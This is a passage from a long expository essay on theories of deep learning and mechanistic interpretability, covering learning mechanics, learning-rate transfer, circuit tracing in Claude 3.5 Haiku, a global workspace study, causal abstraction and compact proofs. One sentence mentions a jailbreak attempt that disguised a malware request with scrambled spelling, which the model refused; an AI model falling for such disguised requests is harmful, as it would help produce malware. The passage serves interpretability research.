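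The framework explains less than even the remaining third, since many attention heads interact with MLPs. Elhage and colleagues hoped to make progress on MLPs by interpreting single neurons but had little success. In a note of February 2023, Chris Olah, who led the project, still called MLPs its biggest weakness and described work on superposition as the main advance since the framework was published. The superposition hypothesis also uses ordinary linear algebra, and researchers have to test by experiment whether it is true of a given network. So when the framework did not explain MLPs, researchers next turned to a new hypothesis about networks, as one would expect in an empirical science. That hypothesis may still need a deeper theory to support it.

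### How much of the dispute is about words

Becker-Kahn replied that he and his critic meant different things by "new mathematics", since his own meaning includes new theorems about old objects. The critic answered that this was "redefining terms", and that physicists also write down equations and prove things about them but call it physics. He said he was more or less on Becker-Kahn's side but would call such theories scientific rather than mathematical.

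It helps to ask what exactly is supposed to be new.

| What is new | An example | In the transformer framework? |
|---|---|---|
| An object | The local learning coefficient, which Lau and colleagues defined for a single trained network | No, tensor products are old |
| A theorem | Watanabe's formula for the volume of weights with low loss | Only a short identity, which Dong and colleagues already had |
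| A proof | A compact proof of a network's accuracy, where running every input would also establish the fact | No |
| An application | Using tensor algebra to read off what a head copies | Yes |

These distinctions leave Becker-Kahn and Leventov little to disagree about regarding the framework. Both can agree that it applies old mathematics in a new way. Leventov can also maintain that it was useful, even if it is not the kind of work Becker-Kahn was asking for.

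They still disagree about what people should do next. Becker-Kahn wants mathematicians to build new theory, whereas Leventov wants specialists from many fields to apply the theories they already have. Dropping the word "new" would not narrow the difference between these plans. The framework is not enough to choose between them either, because it is one success for existing mathematics, on the part of the transformer where that mathematics fits best.

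### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues foresee a learning mechanics that would describe how weights move during training, much as mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects. Theorists of deep learning have an advantage over physicists in that they know the equations of motion exactly, since engineers chose them, and can record every weight and gradient. Developing the theory is still difficult because so many parts interact and nobody can describe the data simply.

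Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging: networks simple enough to solve exactly, limits in which large networks become simpler, empirical laws, theories of training settings, and behaviour that many different networks share.

The simplest solvable case is the deep linear network. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, with suitable data and starting weights, such a network learns each pattern in the data independently of the others. A miniature version has two weights in a row, both equal to w, and has to learn a pattern of strength s by making w² equal to s. Let a = w² be the strength it has learned so far. If the loss is half the squared error and the steps are very small, gradient descent gives

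da/dt = 2a(s − a).

This is the logistic equation, which biologists have long used to model population growth. Learning starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off. Starting from a = 0.001, a pattern of strength 4 is half learned at time 1.04, and a pattern of strength 1 at time 3.45. The network therefore learns stronger patterns earlier, each with its own sudden rise. Non-linear networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones in a similar way.

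The work on limits resembles the derivation of the ideal gas law, which assumes infinitely many particles but works well for real gases. Theorists let the width of the network, the number of neurons in each layer, go to infinity. In the first version of this limit, the weights barely move during training, and the network behaves like a linear model whose error on new data theorists can predict accurately. But its activations for a given input barely change either, so it learns no features. Later theorists found that dividing the final layer's weights by the width, instead of by its square root, makes the other weights move more and restores feature learning. The earlier limit was elegant and easy to analyse, but it left out the learned features that interpretability researchers study. Anyone who follows Becker-Kahn's advice to pursue what is mathematically natural risks a similar omission,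 although in this case other theorists corrected it within a few years.

Scaling laws are empirical laws that predict how a model's error falls as parameters, data and computation increase. Engineers already use them to decide how large a model to train.

### Choosing the learning rate

The clearest practical success concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps in training. Training wastes computation if the steps are too small and becomes unstable if they are too large. Engineers find a good value by trying several, but this takes too much computation for the largest models. They would like to find the value on a small model and reuse it on a large one, but with the usual settings the best value changes as the model gets wider.

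A rough argument explains why. A neuron in a hidden layer of width n adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The weights start out random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel and the sum grows only like √n. Starting with weights of size about 1/√n therefore keeps the sum about the same size at every width. During training, the changes to the weights mostly push the sum in the same direction. With Adam, a common version of gradient descent, each weight changes by about the learning rate η at every step, whatever the size of the gradient, so the neuron's input changes by about n·η. To keep this change the same at every width, η must be proportional to 1/n, so a hidden layer 16 times as wide needs a learning rate 1/16 as large.

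This, together with matching rules for the other layers and the starting weights, is called the maximal update parameterisation. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues tested it in 2022 by tuning the training settings on a model with 40 million parameters and transferring them to one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning used 7% as much computation as training did.

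The argument uses only very old mathematics about how random and coordinated sums grow. Showing that infinitely wide networks can learn features required new theorems, so both sides can again cite this case as support. The argument also makes a prediction that could have failed. But the prediction is about how to train a network well, and one could follow the rule without learning anything about what a particular attention head does.

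### Averages and guarantees

Simon and colleagues have good reason to prefer predictions of average behaviour, given the record of worst-case theory in deep learning. Around 2016 researchers found that standard networks can fit training examples whose labels are random. Nothing learned from random labels helps a network label new examples. A guarantee about performance on new examples that covers everything a network can fit must therefore allow for complete failure, which makes it useless for the same network trained on real labels. A useful theory has to account for the data and the solutions that training finds.

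This preference is a drawback for safety. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a million, fixing the fault changes its average error rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points, so a theory could predict the average almost perfectly and miss the fault. Simon and colleagues list rigorous foundations for AI safety among their goals. A good theory of typical training would help with that, for instance by identifying the quantities a regulator should measure, but a guarantee about rare inputs would still require a bound.

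They also reply to people who think that a theory of deep learning is impossible or unimportant. According to *Quick Paper Review*, one objection they anticipate is that people have tried for decades and mostly failed. Their history of the field suggests an answer. Earlier theorists mainly asked what networks could represent and what one could guarantee about simple models, whereas newer work measures real training and tries to predict the results. They answer the objection that networks are too complex by arguing that a theory need not follow every weight, just as a theory of gases does not follow every molecule. They answer the objection that engineers manage well enough without theory by pointing out that people built steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before much of aerodynamics, and that the theories later improved the machines.

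These replies make a theory plausible, but they don't justify the confidence of the title *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Theorists in 2016 also had sophisticated methods, most of which turned out not to suit real networks. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory plays little part in everyday practice and that no unified treatment of non-linear networks exists yet. The learning-rate result is stronger evidence than the historical analogies because it worked on a large model that people wanted to train.

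### Physics and biology

Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability to be its biology. They do not expect learning mechanics to replace interpretability. Learning mechanics would describe broad quantities such as loss, the speed of learning and the overall geometry of the activations, while interpretability researchers would study the particular mechanisms that training produces.

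As *Quick Paper Review* summarises the proposal, learning mechanics might make the assumptions of interpretability precise or explain how mechanisms arise during training, and interpretability can supply phenomena for theorists to explain. For example, after researchers found the Fourier method for modular addition in a small network, several groups of theorists studied how training leads to such solutions, which they might not have known to explain otherwise.

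Much work remains to make the assumptions of interpretability precise, as the word "feature" shows. Theorists agree only that a network that learns features must change its activations for a given input during training. Interpretability researchers mean something more specific, and a network could meet the theorists' condition without representing any property of the input that a person would recognise.

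The two fields also tend to do best on different networks. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, and they accept this in order to have a simple theory for large models. Interpretability researchers have some of their clearest results in small networks, including the induction head in a transformer with two layers and no MLPs.

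## The case for studying networks as biologists study organisms

The comparison with biology predates the plans for learning mechanics. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, asked in *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* how to judge research on the insides of networks when the field had no agreed methods. Machine learning researchers often wanted a benchmark, a standard test that scores each interpretability method. Researchers who study how people use computers often preferred user studies, which measure whether an explanation helps someone. Olah and colleagues instead suggested working as natural scientists do, with one researcher making a claim about a particular network and others trying to refute it.

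Benchmarks and user studies mostly measure whether a method is useful, and a method can be useful even if its explanations are false. It is hard to say anything both true and interesting about a whole network, so Olah and colleagues examined a few neurons and the weights between them at a time, mainly in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Someone who understands such a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, and a wrong prediction is evidence against the explanation. But we can learn little about the whole model's behaviour from a claim about a few neurons.

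"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" proposed three general claims for others to build on: that features are the basic units of networks and correspond to directions in the space of activations, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. In one of its examples, a network detects dogs facing left and dogs facing right separately, then combines the results. The network could have learned a single detector that ignores direction, so this description could have been false, and anyone with the weights can check it.

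### Observation before measurement

Olah later moved to Anthropic, where he and Adam Jermyn wrote *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), a short defence of looking at networks without reducing what one sees to a number. They point out that biologists discovered cells by looking, many decades before doctors could count white blood cells to study cancer. Most researchers train in mature fields with established measures, and Olah and Jermyn fear that this gives them the wrong instincts for a field where it is still unclear whether "feature" is a sensible concept.

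Olah and Jermyn worry mainly about summary statistics. The statistician Francis Anscombe constructed four small datasets that have nearly the same means, standard deviations and correlation but look very different when plotted. One is a loose cloud around a line, and another is a smooth curve. In the third, all the points but one lie almost exactly on a line, and the stray point lowers the correlation. In the fourth, a single distant point produces the whole correlation. Olah and Jermyn see a similar risk in papers that define a metric for some property and then measure the metric carefully, because error bars don't help if the metric fails to track the property. They made this mistake themselves with a new way of training sparse autoencoders, which looked promising on the summary statistics until they inspected the features. Similarly, in work on indirect object identification, a smaller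 circuit matched the network's score more closely than the full circuit did but left out heads the network uses.

Summary statistics can help researchers choose between hypotheses but rarely help them think of new ones, so they work better in mature fields, where researchers know which hypotheses to compare. A physicist with two theories of gravity can look for a quantity on which they differ. But a physicist in the 1800s who wanted to know how the Sun produces energy could have tested every available explanation and still missed the right one, because nobody knew about nuclear reactions.

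To judge whether an observation is real, Olah and Jermyn look for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that it cannot be noise or come from the instrument and must therefore reflect something in the object. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells pass this test, and would pass even if he had left out hundreds of dull specimens he examined, because no amount of selection produces cells by chance.

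Olah and Jermyn's example from a network is the curve detectors in InceptionV1, neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. The positive weights between detectors in successive layers lie along a curve when the detectors prefer similar angles, while detectors for opposite angles tend to inhibit each other. Olah and Jermyn accept that the meaning of this pattern is debatable, but they think it is far too intricate to be noise.

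A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced a network's answer. Some methods produce detailed maps, but most of the detail comes from the original image, so the maps may reveal little about the network. The weights between curve detectors avoid this problem because they don't change with the image.

Features in language models are closer to saliency maps in this respect. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, and those texts have their own structure. A neat set of examples is therefore weaker evidence than a neat pattern of weights, and it needs support from an intervention or a control, such as a network with random weights.

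### Tracing a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial language models. It compares training to evolution, a simple process that produces intricate results. Lindsey and colleagues hoped that features would play the part that cells play in biology. They add that the comparison is loose, because biologists know what a cell is and nobody has an equally clear definition of a feature.

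Their instrument has to deal with the MLPs, which the algebra of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* could not break into paths. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, solve this by training a substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input and so can take the MLP's place. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of the transcoder's features are

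a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ)),

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Each feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones, so the predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ).

Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the MLP's real output, while a penalty keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

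Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives the replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. On a smaller research model with 18 layers, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of cases, on a test set that excluded tokens the original predicted incorrectly or that were very easy to predict. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed, as uninterpretable "error nodes", and fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. The outputs then match exactly, but only because of the correction, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

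With attention fixed, the features affect one another linearly. If feature s has activation a_s and the weight from s to feature t is w, then s contributes a_s · w to the input of t, and t's total input is the sum of all such contributions. In an attribution graph, these contributions are arrows leading from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine out of ten nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group features with similar meanings by hand.

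Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might first infer that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features then both activate features that promote "Austin".

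The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested it on Haiku itself. They settled the labels and groups before measuring anything. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model produced something other than a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

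Simple memorisation would not explain that answer. But the graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Biologists call this a coherent feedforward loop, in which one element acts on another both directly and through an intermediate, with the same effect. Such loops are common in biological circuits.

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. This result also went against the expectations of Lindsey and colleagues, who had thought the model would improvise and find a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". Intervening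 on these features at other positions did not change the final word. The case is good evidence for exploring before fixing a hypothesis, although the team found such features in only about half the poems they examined.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successes, which they call a biased sample, to prove that certain mechanisms exist. Selecting successes does little to weaken that claim, just as it doesn't matter how many dull specimens Hooke looked at. One convincing case shows that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but we couldn't estimate how often it does from even a dozen hand-picked cases.

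Some of the failures come from fixing the attention weights. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out how an induction head found it. Elhage and colleagues had already explained that step in a small transformer, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might be a step backwards here. In other cases, error nodes hide the computation. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, the model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace the refusal's source.

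Some intervention results are also stronger evidence than others. The procedure holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final output, which the procedure does not guarantee.

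Lindsey and colleagues warn that they would miss many problems, so finding nothing wrong with a model would be only weak evidence that it is safe.

### A global workspace in a language model

In July 2026, another Anthropic team borrowed both the general approach of neuroscience and one of its theories, global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for representations that do the same job in Claude models. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

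They searched for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer ℓ they computed a matrix of derivatives,

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t),

where h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, h_final(t′) is the final stream at the same or a later position t′, and the average runs over positions in a thousand prompts. The matrix gives the average effect of a small change in the middle of the model on the end. Combined with W_U, the matrix that turns the final stream into logits, it assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary. Pushing the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. The team calls the tool the Jacobian lens and the part of an activation that a few of these directions can make up, usually no more than 25, the J-space. This part never accounted for more than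 10% of the variation in the activations.

The lens picks out directions by their effect on words, so the J-space should influence what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether it has more influence than the rest of the activation. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and swapped its representation for that of another item. The new item was among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the J-space part, and in 5% when they swapped everything else with the same strength, even though the J-space part carried only 6–7% of the variation in these representations.

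The tests of reasoning are more informative, because the definition of the lens does not require the J-space to hold steps that the model never outputs. One question was how many legs the animal that spins webs has. To answer it, the model has to identify the spider without naming it. "Spider" appeared in the lens, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swaps produced the predicted new answer in 70% of cases on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. On a set of 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues again separated the J-space part of the representation from the rest. Swapping the J-space part worked in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the rest, which fell to 6% when they prevented the change from re-entering the J-space.

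A workspace should also let many processes use the same information. The team replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. Across 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers, the right answer ranked first in only 76, or in 101 when the swap was made at double strength. Another experiment tested whether a model can hold a thought on request. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens. A concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when it was given no instruction.

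The theory also predicts that routine processing can bypass the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When the model was asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. When the team removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests and sentiment classification barely changed.

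These experiments clearly improve on the 2025 case studies, because the researchers counted successes over sets of trials and compared the J-space with the rest of the activation. They also found the same kind of hidden intermediate step as in the Dallas example, using a different tool and newer models. However, the two teams overlap, and both work for the company whose models they studied.

The theory is harder to refute than it looks from the results. Number words were among the concepts that swapped poorly, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace or that the lens may fail to find them inside it. Because either explanation is possible, a failed swap isn't clear evidence against the theory. The team also suggests that one could define a task as automatic for a language model if it does not depend on the J-space. That would make the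 claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition. The Spanish experiment is stronger evidence because its contrast between continuing a text and answering questions about it does not rely on that definition.

The model also doesn't reproduce the brain's architecture. Global workspace theory describes separate processors that compete for entry to the workspace and signals that travel back to them in loops, whereas a transformer has no obviously separate processors and passes information forward through its layers. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the neuronal version of the theory, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, during which the report changed partly in response to their questions. Such help is a practical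 benefit of the analogy, since people who have tested a theory on brains know which experiments might produce evidence against it.

### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue philosophically for studying sufficiently complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. The engineers' design doesn't explain what a trained network has learned, so researchers need the strategies of the life sciences: dividing a system into working parts, locating them, and manipulating them systematically. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A saliency map could have highlighted the label but not explained why CLIP relied on the word. Researchers found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to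 its written name, which explained the mistake and made similar ones easy to predict. Kästner and Crook accept that such work takes more time and labour than applying a ready-made method to a single decision.

The analogy also leads researchers to expect trained networks to be untidy. Organisms often have several ways of doing the same thing, and Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every prompt they examined. GPT-2 small also has backup heads that take over when researchers disable the usual ones, a kind of redundancy that biologists see in organisms.

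Ayonrinde and Jaburi class interpretability as a natural science of mathematical objects and call it "the strange science". They define a mechanistic explanation as one that concerns the model itself rather than the wider system around it (model-level), refers to things that really exist inside the model (ontic), traces the steps from cause to effect (causal-mechanistic), and makes predictions that could turn out false (falsifiable). The Dallas explanation does well on three of these conditions. Whether it is ontic depends on whether the "Texas" features exist in Haiku or only in the transcoder, so the interventions on Haiku itself matter a great deal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the whole project depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise.

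The analogy with biology is weakest on how much access researchers have to what they study. An interpretability researcher can read every activation exactly, change any number in the network and rerun it on the same input as often as they like, whereas a biologist cannot put an animal through the same day twice with one cell altered. Measurement noise and differences between specimens explain a good deal of the uncertainty in biology, but they are rarely a good reason for uncertainty about a network. For a small enough circuit, researchers can even replace some experiments with a derivation from the weights, as Elhage and colleagues did for attention heads.

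Exact access can also expose the weaknesses of naturalistic observation. Addition is simple enough that researchers can record a feature's activity on every problem in the range they study. When Ameisen and colleagues did this for Haiku, they found they had mislabelled many features by looking only at example texts. For instance, they had mistaken a feature that detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 for one that represents sums ending in 5. They expect the problem to be worse for vaguer concepts, such as the many kinds of refusal, where nobody can list every case.

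Researchers have exact access only to weights and activations. They see features through a trained instrument that makes errors, so the microscope comparison fits features better than it fits the network as a whole. Anyone can repeat an experiment on GPT-2 small, but outsiders cannot check the Dallas result on Haiku because Anthropic has not released the weights of its Claude models. They can still try the same methods on open models.

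Researchers who have a network's weights can set a standard that no biologist could meet. Ameisen and colleagues say that a good account should ideally predict how changing any feature, at any layer, affects any other feature. In their tests, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. When they made the same change in the original model and in the version used to build the graph, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew with each layer, and predictions many layers later were much worse.

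## The case for formal tests of an explanation

Some researchers want more than convincing case studies. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Abstraction* that claims about a network's structure can be "held to the highest standard of rigorous falsification through experimentation", because researchers can measure and change every variable in the network with perfect precision. Researchers should therefore state in advance what would count as a match between explanation and network, then check whether the network meets that condition.

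Proponents of formal tests want to rule out just-so stories, explanations that sound plausible but have nothing to do with what happens inside the model. Any useful explanation has to simplify, so researchers need to know which simplifications are faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, add that researchers need a way to settle disagreements. In one case, two teams gave contradictory explanations of the same model that both looked valid, and the field had no agreed criterion for choosing between them.

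### An algorithm, a network and a map

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and we suspect that it computes a + b first and then adds c. We can test this with causal abstraction.

The low-level model is the network itself. Its variables are the inputs, activations and outputs, and each has a rule that determines its value from the others. The high-level model is the algorithm we suspect the network implements, with inputs a, b and c, an intermediate variable S = a + b, and an output Y = S + c. The map assigns each variable of the algorithm to a group of variables in the network, called its site, and translates the activations at that site into values of the variable. Sites cannot overlap, and the map ignores activations outside them.

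For intermediate variables, Geiger and colleagues obtain the translation by running the algorithm and the network on the same inputs. The algorithm gives S = 9 on the input (4, 5, 6), so the network's activations at the site for S on that input are translated as 9. If two inputs with different values of a + b produce identical activations there, no consistent translation exists and the explanation fails.

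We can't tell from outputs alone whether the network uses this algorithm, because a network that computes b + c and then adds a gives the same answers. We have to intervene, and an interchange intervention does this by applying activation patching to both the network and the algorithm. We take the activation at one site from a run on a source input, patch it into a run on a base input, change the algorithm's matching variable in the same way, and compare the outputs.

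If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), S changes from 3 to 9 in the algorithm while c stays at 3, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the network outputs 6, the site has no effect on the answer. If it outputs 15, the site probably holds the whole sum.

An output of 12 supports the explanation, but a single swap is weak evidence. If the site held b + c instead, the swap would give 5 + 6 + 1, which is also 12. Both explanations give the same output because each number in the source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base. With (4, 5, 10) as the source, the swap still gives 12 if the site holds a + b, but gives 16 if it holds b + c.

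The general condition is

τ(L after intervention i) = H after intervention ω(i),

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates an intervention on one into the matching intervention on the other. If the equation holds for every intervention the map covers, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This asks more of an explanation than most activation patching does. Wang and colleagues patched the heads of GPT-2 small to see how far the score moved, whereas here the algorithm has to predict the output of each swap.

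Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small network that compares shapes. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. In the base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". In the source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), the first pair doesn't match. If the source's result for the first pair replaces the base's, both results are "no match", and the answer should become "true".

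With three shapes there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so each result has 81² = 6,561 possible swaps. Swapping both results from separate sources gives 81³ = 531,441 more. The network passed all of them, but only because Geiger and colleagues had set its weights by hand to follow the algorithm. The example shows what passing means, but it isn't evidence of how often trained networks pass.

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers usually report the interchange intervention accuracy:

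IIA = (swaps where the network's output equals the algorithm's) / (all swaps tried).

If we draw single digits at random, a network whose site holds b + c matches the prediction for a + b in only 6.7% of swaps, even though it always adds correctly. If the base and source are always the same input, the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

The score is an average, so it depends on which pairs the researcher draws, and it can be high even if the explanation always fails on one kind of input. Geiger and colleagues note that an earlier definition used the largest error over all interventions, which is much harder to satisfy. The test also requires someone to have thought of an algorithm to try. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), the field still lacks a general logic for inferring formal claims about mechanisms from experimental results.

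Another argument for the framework is that it describes many methods in the same terms. A test of behaviour alone corresponds to an algorithm with only an input and an output. Activation patching, ablation and sparse autoencoders also fit the definitions, so researchers can see which hypothesis each experiment tests.

The framework also specifies what an explanation leaves out. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers with three neurons, which compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁ and x₁ + x₂ and replace any negative result with zero. Half the sum of the three is the larger number. For 5 and 3, the neurons give 2, 0 and 8, and half of 10 is 5. Geiger and colleagues turn this network into the algorithm "if x₁ is at least as large as x₂, output x₁; otherwise output x₂". They drop the third neuron and connect the inputs directly to the output, merge the other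 two neurons into one variable, and record only whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. Every map in the theory is a combination of these operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values.

### Searching for a rotated subspace

In the examples so far, each site is a group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to features that are directions in the space of activations, and one of their examples uses only two neurons. They store two bits, x₁ and x₂, rotated by 20 degrees:

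y₁ = 0.94·x₁ + 0.34·x₂
y₂ = −0.34·x₁ + 0.94·x₂

To check whether both bits are 1, the network undoes the rotation and outputs 1 only if the bits add up to 2. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 0). Swapping x₁ should give the bits (1, 1) and the output 1. If we swap the neuron y₁ instead, the activations become (0.94, 0.94). They decode to bits of about 0.56 and 1.20, which add up to 1.77, so the network outputs 0. We would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent x₁. If we undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate again, the network outputs 1 as predicted.

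Here we know the angle. In a trained network with hundreds of activations per layer, we don't, and *distributed alignment search* looks for the right rotation by gradient descent. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of directions k. The search starts with k random directions r₁, …, r_k, each of length 1 and all perpendicular to one another. For each pair of inputs, it replaces the base activation h_base with

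h_new = h_base + Σᵢ (rᵢ · (h_source − h_base)) rᵢ.

This gives the activation the source's values along the chosen directions and leaves it unchanged in all others. The network then finishes its calculation. In the addition example, the algorithm predicts 12, so gradient descent turns the directions slightly to make the output 12 more likely. It repeats this over many pairs of inputs without changing the network's weights. The researcher then measures the interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that the search hasn't used.

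The test needs new pairs because the search optimises the score that researchers report. Restricting the map to rotations also matters, because a later theorem shows that almost any algorithm can pass the test if the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

### Proofs about a trained network

An interchange test covers only the swaps that someone has run. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted a claim that covers every possible input. They trained one-layer transformers with one attention head and no MLP on Max-of-K, a task in which the model reads K whole numbers and outputs the largest. In the main experiment, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63. The team trained 151 models from different random starts, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

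With 64 possible tokens at each of 4 positions, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its accuracy, and Gross and colleagues chose K = 4 because it was the longest sequence for which they could do this. The method is infeasible for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's, which allows more than 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of four tokens.

A compact proof is cheaper. It has two parts:

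- A calculation C that takes a model's weights and returns a number.
- A mathematical argument that, for any weights in this architecture, the number C returns is never higher than the model's true accuracy.

People have to work out the argument only once. Running C on a particular model's weights then gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for that model. Gross and colleagues measure the length of the proof by the number of arithmetic operations C needs, and its tightness by the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy. Proving that accuracy is at least zero takes no computation but is useless, while brute force gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. An understanding of the model should make it possible to find a proof that is shorter than brute force and guarantees an accuracy above zero.

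They first explained the models with ordinary interpretability methods, including Elhage and colleagues' split into QK and OV circuits. The head attends more to larger numbers. Its attention score rises by about 1.24 when a number increases by 1, and softmax turns this into about 3.4 times as much attention. If the input contains 50 and 47, the head gives 50 about 40 times as much attention as 47. It then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers and the direct path from input to output hardly matter.

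This structure removes most of the cases. Let w be some wrong answer. The model errs if w gets at least as high a logit as the right answer, and if we ignore the small effect of position, the difference between those logits is

d + (Σⱼ e^(sⱼ) · gⱼ) / (Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)).

Here sⱼ is the attention score of number j, gⱼ is how far copying that number favours w over the right answer, and d is the contribution of the direct path. The denominator is positive, so multiplying by it doesn't change the sign, and the model errs exactly when

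Σⱼ e^(sⱼ) · (gⱼ + d) ≥ 0.

Each number in the input now contributes its own term to the sum. Suppose we keep the largest number, which determines the right answer, and the last number, which determines the scores and d, and replace each of the others with whichever of them has the largest term. The sum can only rise, so if the model errs on the original input, it also errs on the simplified one. A model that is right on all the simplified versions of an input is therefore right on the input itself.

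A simplified input contains at most three different numbers, so even for longer sequences the number of cases is about 64³ times a much smaller factor that depends on K. This cubic proof needs about 34 million operations instead of 141 trillion and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. The guarantee is lower than the model's actual accuracy because the proof assumes the worst order for the numbers and counts an input as wrong if any of its simplified versions fails.

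Shorter proofs can't go through all combinations of three numbers, so they have to use more of the explanation, for example that the attention score depends almost entirely on how large a number is. Gross and colleagues wrote 100 such proof strategies. With brute force and the cubic proof, that made 102, and they ran them on all 151 models. They also checked the approach on another 604 models with other values of K.

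| Proof | Operations (rounded) | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
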